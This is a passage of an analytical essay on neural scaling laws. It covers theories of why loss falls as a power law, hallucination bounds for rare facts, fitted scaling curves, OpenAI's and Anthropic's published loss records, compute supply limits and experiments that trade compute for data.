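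The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, loss fell with size at a rate that implies a is about 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall as k^−1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which parts of a small model they seemed to rely on, and measured how quickly group size fell with rank. The exponent they measured, 1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, is consistent with the prediction, but the uncertainty is more than twice the value of a itself.

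They also found that predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. This fits poorly with a theory of discrete skills unless most tokens depend on many skills at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a milder version of the theory, where networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. It also derives the power law in the quanta's frequencies from more basic assumptions, whereas Michaud and colleagues assumed it.

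### Separate limits for parameters, data and compute

A network may fail to learn a pattern it has seen many times because training stopped too early. *Effective Frontiers* works out how far down the ranking a network gets when one of three resources (parameters, examples or training steps) is scarce and the other two are plentiful. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of training steps.

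| Scarce resource | Avoidable error falls as | Increase that halves the error (a = 1) | Increase that halves the error (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | N^−a, or more slowly if the network uses them inefficiently | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| Examples, n | n^(−a/(1+a)) | 4 times | 2,000 times |
| Training steps, t | t^(−a/(2(1+a))) | 16 times | 4 million times |

The last row assumes that the number of steps needed to learn a pattern grows as the square of its rarity. If a pattern appears a tenth as often, each appearance also removes only about a tenth as much of the remaining error, so the network needs about 100 times as many steps. Michaud and colleagues assumed only that rarer patterns appear less often, which implies ten times as many steps. Under either assumption, a network learns rare patterns last, even if the dataset contains all of them.

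The second effect comes from an analysis of deep linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. *Effective Frontiers* tests the theory on a small network that learns to copy 1,000 separate tokens. The measured data exponents came within 0.03 of the predictions for five different tails. The exponent linking rarity to training steps varied more, from about 1.65 to 2.5, so a pattern ten times rarer took between 45 and 310 times as many steps. These results are good evidence for the algebra but not for its application to language, because the task was designed so that learning to copy one token doesn't help with any other. The network was also trained with stochastic gradient descent, and the optimisers that developers use for language models might learn rare and common patterns at more similar rates.

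If the theory does carry over, it supports both sides of the dispute about compute. More compute would keep improving how well a model learns rare patterns long after developers had run out of new data, but it could do nothing for patterns missing from the data. Developers could save most of this compute by showing the network rare patterns more often. Under the squared relationship, making a pattern ten times as common would cut the necessary steps a hundredfold. But developers would need to know which patterns matter and find examples of them.

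### Is the power law in the data or the network?

These theories assume that the power law comes from the data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended this view in 2026, arguing that natural data should follow a power law because the world is hierarchical. A book has a theme, a plot, paragraphs and sentences, and an organism has organs, cells and molecules. Each level has many more distinctions than the one above it, but each distinction is rarer. If these effects roughly cancel, every level contains about as much to learn as the one above it.

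For example, under Zipf's law a word's frequency is proportional to 1/k, where k is its rank, so a word picked at random from a text is about as likely to rank between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. By contrast, a million coin flips contain only one thing to learn, the coin's bias, even though the sequence looks complicated. Millidge therefore expects scaling to continue until the network has learned all the structure in the data or something prevents it from learning more.

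*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) supports this view by using two statistical properties of text to predict how loss falls as training data increases. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in models trained on random walks over graphs, even though the data contained no explicit power law. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) also reports that different kinds of network trained on the same data develop different power laws in their internal matrices, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

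The leading rival account is based on geometry. A network of width m represents each feature of its input as a direction in an m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. Networks represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition, but the overlaps cause errors.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this in a toy network with up to 10,240 features and a setting that controlled the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on their frequencies, much as in the quantization model. With a lot of overlap, it represented every feature imperfectly, and its loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, because the squared overlap between directions averages about 1/m.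 This happened whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The frequencies affected the exponent only when they were very unequal.

In four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues found that loss fell with model width m as m^−0.91, close to their prediction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the cause. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the measured overlaps predict the change in loss.

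Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this account to training time. As a network's predictions become more confident, its gradients shrink. They argue that this makes the avoidable loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, regardless of the data's details. If so, rare patterns would affect the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found loss exponents close to one third in language models, along with some of the internal changes expected from this mechanism.

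This would support the view that compute can replace data. Liu and Gore suggest that training may run short of steps before it runs short of unique text, so repeating the same text could reduce the loss further, provided that the text is good and diverse enough. To reconcile the two accounts, they also propose that frequencies may matter most early in training and the network's own dynamics later. Theories based on language statistics predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which match the early part of training, while the exponent later in training is closer to one third.

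I expect both mechanisms to operate in real models, but the distinction between them matters less for factual knowledge than for average loss. However a network arranges its features, it can't recall a stranger's birthday that never appeared in its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turns the point about birthdays into a theorem about calibrated models and arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In the paper's sense, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text that often on average.

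The proof starts with how often real text states facts that weren't in the training data. A calibrated model must give about the same total probability to statements that weren't in its training data. Because the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are usually far more false ones, most of this probability goes to falsehoods.

A method devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how often new facts will turn up. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data by the total number of examples. In the earlier case with a = 1, about 89 patterns would have appeared exactly once after 10,000 examples. Dividing 89 by 10,000 gives 0.89%, which is the unseen share in the table. The same unseen share that produces a scaling law therefore also sets a minimum rate of factual error. In its simplest form, the theorem gives this bound for at least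 99% of possible training sets:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

F is the number of facts and H the number of possible falsehoods. For statements about who ate what, where, when and why, H is so large that the third term is negligible. But a person has only 364 possible wrong birthdays, which makes that term about 0.82, so this version of the bound is almost useless for birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) notes that another version gives no useful limit once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, although Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an extra assumption.

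*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap for birthdays. It compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether they are valid. Leaving aside small corrections, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when judging an equal mix of valid and invalid ones. The correction for the number of falsehoods is now only 1/364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

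Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, or on arithmetic, which follows rules. When models invent references, the cause must be something else, such as too few parameters, and a larger or better model could fix it. But adding parameters doesn't weaken their theorem's bound on errors for facts seen once, because that bound depends on the data, not the model's size.

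### Guessing, abstaining and looking things up

The bound applies to models that imitate text well, not to one that always answers "I don't know" and so never states a falsehood. Developers can change a model's behaviour in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after this stage because most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about people's birthdays, and a model can reliably answer 80 of them. It scores 80 if it leaves the other 20 blank. Guessing should raise its score to about 80.05, but would also produce about 20 false statements. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. If the test instead took away a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score about 60, and guessing would raise the expected score only when an answer was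 more than 50% likely to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three popular chatbots also failed to give the correct title or year of his dissertation without searching the web. These cases show that large models can guess at obscure facts, but they don't measure how accuracy rises with the number of times a fact appears in training.

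The theory suggests that such a measurement would show that a larger model does better on facts that appear a few times, because it has more room to store them and may learn them from fewer examples. It should do little better on arbitrary facts that never appear. Abstaining should replace many of the remaining errors with blank answers, which makes the model more trustworthy but doesn't increase the number of questions it answers correctly.

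Searching should help most with obscure facts, because the model no longer has to remember them. The statistical argument for errors does not apply when the model can check its answer against a text. Kalai and Vempala cite a report by OpenAI that it had reduced GPT-4's errors about supplied texts by more than its errors about the world. But a search tool can find only what somebody has recorded, such as a birthday in a public register, and not the date of the next financial crash.

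### A rising price without a wall

If a is 0.1, every tenfold increase in examples removes about 19% of the remaining error, however many examples the learner has already seen. Progress never stops, but the absolute gains shrink. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 lowers the error by 15 percentage points, while going from 100 billion to a trillion lowers it by only two.

The rival account also predicts that each further improvement will take more compute than the last, though the increase is less steep. In Liu and Gore's version, the avoidable loss falls as the sixth root of compute when developers choose the best size and shape of model, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, that will take three years. The next halving will take another three years and cost 64 times as much as the first, before accounting for any fall in the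 price of computing.

These resource estimates assume that developers keep using the same methods and data mix, which they don't. Millidge gives the example of advanced mathematics, which is rare on ordinary web pages. If filtering and synthetic data raise it from about the millionth rank in frequency to between the ten-thousandth and the hundred-thousandth, a model may need only a tenth to a hundredth of the resources to learn it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites earlier work in which careful data selection improved performance faster than a power law would predict.

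Continued improvement also depends on a supply of new examples. With a fixed dataset, the lookup table's error cannot fall below the unseen share, however much compute is used. That share is 9.5% after a trillion examples if a is 0.1. A network that generalises can do better, but only on patterns that have something in common with those it has seen.

The theory also weights every mistake equally, which is reasonable for predicting words but not for preventing disasters. Suppose a is 1 and the harm from a mistake on the k-th pattern grows as the square root of k, so mistakes on rarer patterns do more harm. Total harm then falls as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), and a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. If harm grows in proportion to k and there are infinitely many patterns, the expected harm is infinite however much data the learner has seen, even though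 its error rate keeps falling.

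## Measured scaling curves of language models

Researchers measured power laws in language models before Hutter and others worked out why such laws might arise. The measured scaling curves are the main evidence that more compute keeps improving the models, but critics use the same curves to argue that the improvements require far too much compute.

### The fits of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on web text and found that loss fell as a power of whichever resource was scarce. *The wall confronting large language models* lists their exponents, and the other columns are calculated from these exponents.

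| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.075 | 16% | 10,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times |

These formulas have no constant for irreducible loss, so taken literally they predict that loss will approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues didn't believe that, since nobody can predict every next word, and they expected the curves to flatten eventually. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor into the formula. After training more than 400 models, they arrived at:

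L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16. The predicted loss is 1.94, of which only 0.25 is avoidable. If a developer divides extra compute well between parameters and data, the avoidable part is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute then removes 30% of it, and 91 times removes half. Because most of the loss is unavoidable, ten times the compute lowers the total by only 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86.

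Researchers can only estimate the floor by extrapolating the curve, and small changes to the fit move it a lot. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed much of the data from one of Hoffmann's published graphs and estimated a floor of 1.82 instead of the original 1.69. Under the new fit, the avoidable part of Chinchilla's loss is 0.16, about a third less than under the original.

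The two teams also disagreed about how to use extra compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about threefold. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla did better. So even a smooth curve that fits well can mislead people about whether a model needs more parameters or more data.

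### The argument from small exponents

In *The wall confronting large language models*, the computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi judge language models by the standards of numerical simulation. The designers of a simulation know its error and how fast that error shrinks as they add computation. Coveney and Succi treat a language model's loss as the same kind of quantity and compare the exponents that describe how fast each shrinks. They take 0.1 as a generous round figure for the language-model exponent.

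| Method | Exponent | Resources needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid in one dimension | 2 | 3 times |
| Monte Carlo simulation (random sampling) | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Language model, generous round figure | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ times |
| Language model, Kaplan's exponent for compute | 0.05 | 10²⁰ times |
| Avoidable loss only, Hoffmann's fit | 0.15 | 3 million times |

If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would take 17 years to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ and 33 years to grow by a factor of 10²⁰. Developers would run out of electricity and money long before then.

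Coveney and Succi accept that an exponent of 0.1 is good compared with grid methods, which get worse as dimensions are added. A second-order grid has an exponent below 0.1 above 20 dimensions, and text has thousands. They still consider 0.1 far too low in absolute terms.

They attribute the small exponents to non-Gaussian fluctuations. On their account, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) turns normally distributed inputs into outputs with more extreme values, which makes uncertainty hard to reduce by averaging. They support this with an analogy between a transformer's layers and the steps of a dynamical system, and with a finding that random networks of a common type are non-Gaussian. Non-Gaussian fluctuations alone don't explain the exponents, because averages of non-Gaussian quantities still converge with an exponent of 0.5 as long as the variance is finite.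 The variance would have to be infinite. Small exponents can also arise without fluctuations. Hutter's lookup table never makes a mistake on a pattern it has seen, and its exponent is 0.09 if the tail of rare patterns is long enough.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling compute brings poor returns, without offering a theory of why. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute on Kaplan's fit. He attributes AI's rapid improvement to companies' willingness to increase spending enormously, not to the efficiency of that spending.

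Ord's factor of a million depends on counting the floor as loss that compute ought to remove. In Hoffmann's fit, halving only the avoidable part of the loss takes 91 times as much compute. That is still expensive, but developers have already paid for increases of that size.

### Loss is not error

A more basic difficulty is that loss doesn't measure mistakes, as Coveney and Succi concede. In a simulation, zero error means a perfect answer, but driving a language model's loss too low can overtrain it and make its output worse. They therefore call loss a "pseudo-metric" and conclude that a falling loss doesn't always mean success. By the same reasoning, a model could still be making good progress while its loss falls slowly.

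Suppose a mathematical proof contains 100 tokens where a wrong choice ruins the proof, and a model has a 97% chance of getting each one right. It completes the proof 5% of the time. If the chance rises to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.03 to 0.01, but if such tokens make up 1% of all text, the average loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too little for a researcher to notice on a scaling curve.

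The example also partly supports the sceptics. With 1,000 critical tokens, the better model would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. Long tasks need very low error rates, and average loss doesn't reliably show whether a model has reached them.

Average loss is an equally poor measure of how well a model foresees events. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on something no one could have predicted, such as the size of an earthquake in a news report, and the loss on those tokens is 3. They add only 0.003 to the average. A model could learn everything else about language without getting better at foreseeing earthquakes, and its scaling curve would still look excellent. These curves therefore can't show whether the claim about uncertainty is true.

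Coveney and Succi cited GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as a sign of the wall. It cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-4o, and they judged that it brought no substantial improvement in mathematics and science. Much more evidence about OpenAI's models is now available.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models (models before any reinforcement learning or other post-training) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most AI techniques merely harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. Pachocki also proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure when they set safety limits.

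The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A test of prediction is worthless if the model has already seen the answers, and a company can be fairly sure that its unpublished code isn't on the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff who called the codebase their best test and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for a company's code.)

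According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's post reports a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

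If we treat loss as error, this fall in loss is a reduction of less than a quarter. Yet over the same period, language models went from a chatbot that often failed at school mathematics to a system that produced new results. Reinforcement learning accounts for part of that difference, but the record still makes it hard to believe that small falls in loss are worthless.

Nobody knows how close these models are to the irreducible loss. If it is 0.5 on OpenAI's code, the avoidable loss fell from 0.49 to 0.26, or by about half. If it is 0.7, the avoidable loss fell from 0.29 to 0.06, and little remains to gain. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that Pachocki's post lists the unknown irreducible loss as a difficulty.

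### How sharp was the break?

OpenAI released pretraining loss figures for 13 models, and the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the figures for all but one, an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

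The multiple depends heavily on which period before the break is used as the baseline. Most of the earlier fall in loss was the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Loss then barely changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. The line's slope of 0.022 a year averages the quick drop and the long flat stretch. The pace of 2026 is only about twice that of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took about a year.

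Some of the flat stretch may come from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 on each, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, equally good predictions will have a loss of 1.00 per token. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, which would hide some progress after GPT-4. The test set is also small, and Ord worries that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact of measurement.

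Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, so testing them on code makes them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general, at least for open models. This answers the criticism only in part, because OpenAI's data mix could have shifted more than theirs.

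### Delayed research or a faster pace

A steeper fall in loss could come from more compute, better training methods, better data, or research that AI has sped up. The record contains only dates and losses, so we can't use it to tell these causes apart.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had a backlog of ideas and more computing hardware than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could scale up further after Spud. The largest runs take an estimated three or four months, which fits the five- or six-month gap gw infers between Spud and GPT-6.2. This account is partly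 guesswork, and gw offers it as a baseline hypothesis.

The two readings imply different times for OpenAI to reduce its loss from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. At the pace since February 2026, this would take about five or six months. If the backlog is used up and the old rate returns, it will take around three years. At the average rate over the whole period from GPT-4 to 0.76, roughly 0.04 a year, it would take between one and a half and two years.

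Anthropic's record gives the backlog theory some support. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw's account would suggest a weaker rebound at Anthropic, which had no long pause. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the acceleration that remains at Anthropic. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

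### Ability gained at the same loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has reservations about using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, so a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

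Language models can become much more capable without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Those scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year on that index, so the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress.

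Ivanov estimated the share of progress that comes without any fall in loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted each model's index score to its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, which puts the share at 52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The rest of the progress, about half, accompanied better prediction of text. The leading closed models may differ, and a correlation across 19 models can't show what would happen if loss stopped falling.

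The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall sharply in early 2026, but the Epoch index and a similar one from METR show no change in trend at that time. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from three METR researchers that could explain the difference. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering, and doing this better can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly constant. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly through longer reasoning while their loss was flat, and then through better pretraining.

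Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived in 2024, during the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning puzzles, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. However, WeirdML had just one year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks, such as software tests, can mark millions of practice answers. Tasks without such checks may not have sped up. This matters for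 uncertain environments because forecasts of next year's wars, for example, can't be marked until next year, and even then they provide only one year's worth of marked answers.

Verifiers changed what developers could achieve with compute, but reinforcement learning still has steeply diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that it takes about 10,000 times the training compute to match the gain from letting a model do 100 times as much computation when it answers.

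### The graph nobody has published

OpenAI plots improvement against dates, so readers can't see how much compute it took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, outsiders can't check whether Kaplan's or Hoffmann's exponents still hold at the largest scales.

Even that graph would mix several causes, because the newer models also had better methods and different data, which can matter as much as compute. The AI company Magic reports, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. The run took around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about half a million dollars. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and its model predicted text better than every publicly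 available open base model. For comparison, on Hoffmann's fit, a developer who used 50 times the compute with an unchanged recipe would remove about 45% of the avoidable loss.

The effects of compute and better algorithms are hard to separate, so the evidence above doesn't prove that compute hardly matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improved methods help more as training runs grow. In Davidson's made-up example, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs four times as efficient. A historian would credit the algorithm with the fourfold gain, even though it also required the larger amount of compute.

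A developer could separate the effects of compute and method by training the old recipe and the new one at both a small and a large scale, on the same data. The improvement from scaling up the old recipe would measure the contribution of compute alone, and the improvement from switching recipes at the small scale would measure that of method alone. Any gain beyond the sum of these two in the large run with the new recipe would depend on having both. The large run with the old recipe is the expensive part, because the developer would be paying for a model it already knows is out of date. The studies of 2020 and 2022 held methods and data sources fixed in roughly this way, but their models were tiny by present standards.

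### Could compute itself run short?

If loss keeps falling as compute grows, the supply of compute may become the limit on further improvement. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* (2025) argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between the decision to start a project and the finished model. A company can buy chips for an existing building within months, but new data centres, power plants and chip factories take years to build.

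Whether this slows growth depends on how far ahead companies commit. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years. If companies wait for the results of one system before they order the next, and the wait grows by a year each time, the following tenfold increases will take 2.7 and 3.7 years. Annual growth would drop to 2.4-fold and then 1.9-fold. Companies can avoid the slowdown by ordering several steps in advance, but they risk paying for data centres they don't need.

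Models pretrained on the systems of 2024 probably used 8 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. Systems that draw about two gigawatts could raise that to about 900 times GPT-4's compute for the models of 2028 to 2030, a 60-fold to 110-fold increase. On Hoffmann's fit, that increase is about enough to halve the avoidable loss once. After that, pretraining compute would probably grow much more slowly unless AI companies were earning something like a trillion dollars a year. If it grew by 50% a year, the next halving would take 11 years instead of a little over three.

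Newer figures don't yet show such a slowdown in results. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest runs have grown fourfold a year, but this is an average over a decade and could hide a recent change. However, OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026. Magic's 50-fold saving is nearly as large as the expected gain in hardware from 2024 to the end of the decade. The largest developers' current methods are probably already better than those behind open models. If these developers can find further savings of that size, they could keep lowering the loss for some time with the chips they have.

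Finding those savings also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if AI did the work of ten times as many researchers with the same computers, progress would be 3.5 times as fast. With ten times the computers as well, it would be ten times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after counting the extra research compute that a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. A chip shortage would therefore slow both training runs and the search for ways to use fewer chips.

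## Experiments that trade compute for data

A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years. Patel thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and used compute to produce some of it.

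If that is right, compute will help least where nobody can supply the data, as with wars and financial crashes. Researchers can test how far compute makes up for missing data by holding the dataset fixed and increasing compute.

### People and models compared

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the recorded version of the essay, Patel answers several objections to the comparison, including the claim that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters fill terabytes, so the genome is too small to store a trained network. Evolution may instead have produced good rules for learning. Because a short rule can replace a lot of data, this would explain the gap, but it wouldn't close it. In the coin example, a single fact about the mint eliminated the estimation error.

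Others point out that people also learn from what they see and feel. Counting that would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. But deaf people who sign and read take in less sound and fewer than the 200 million words, and are just as intelligent.

Part of the gap also reflects breadth, because a model learns about far more subjects than any person does. Patel's best answer is that models still need huge numbers of examples for each additional skill after pretraining, whereas an educated adult can learn a new programming language with far less instruction. A critic in the debate over *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests equalizing the data by giving an algorithm years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours in a real car. The critic argues that no existing algorithm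 could learn to drive that way, or somebody would have done it already.

### What infinitely many parameters would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so size might close the gap. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. To find out how much size could help, Patel turned to Hoffmann's formula, in which one term shrinks with the number of parameters and another with the number of training tokens, D. The calculation has four steps:

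1. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when shifting a little compute between parameters and data makes no difference. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this happens when the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term.
2. The avoidable loss is then 1.82 times the data term.
3. Infinitely many parameters would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold with no change in the loss.
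4. The data term is proportional to D^(−0.28), so it grows that much when D shrinks by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. The figure is the same at every scale if the developer divides compute optimally. In Chinchilla, the parameter term is only about half the data term, so the saving would be about 4.4. Neither figure makes much difference to a gap of 50,000.

Hoffmann's formula describes models that see each token once, and it implies that a larger dataset lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens, with as many passes over the text as worked best. Extra data helped the large models more than the small ones. A formula that links the terms for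 model size and dataset size predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Hoffmann's.

Linking the terms doesn't necessarily weaken Patel's conclusion. The simplest linked formula that Xu and colleagues tested follows from the quantization model, in which a network's size and data both limit its skills. If we repeat the four steps with that formula, infinitely many parameters reduce the data needed by only about half.

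A more serious limitation is that the calculation considers only building a bigger network, when a developer with unlimited compute could also use it in other ways.

### More passes and more models

The simplest alternative is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested this in about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion. According to a formula fitted to such runs, U unique tokens repeated for R passes after the first are worth about U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15)) fresh tokens.

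| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the dataset |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The results in the bottom rows are optimistic. In some runs, such as those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training because the models were overfitting, meaning they were learning quirks of the text they had seen.

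Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for better ways to use the compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's estimate for a person's first eighteen years. With ordinary methods, adding more passes over the data or more parameters eventually made the model worse. A network with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million.

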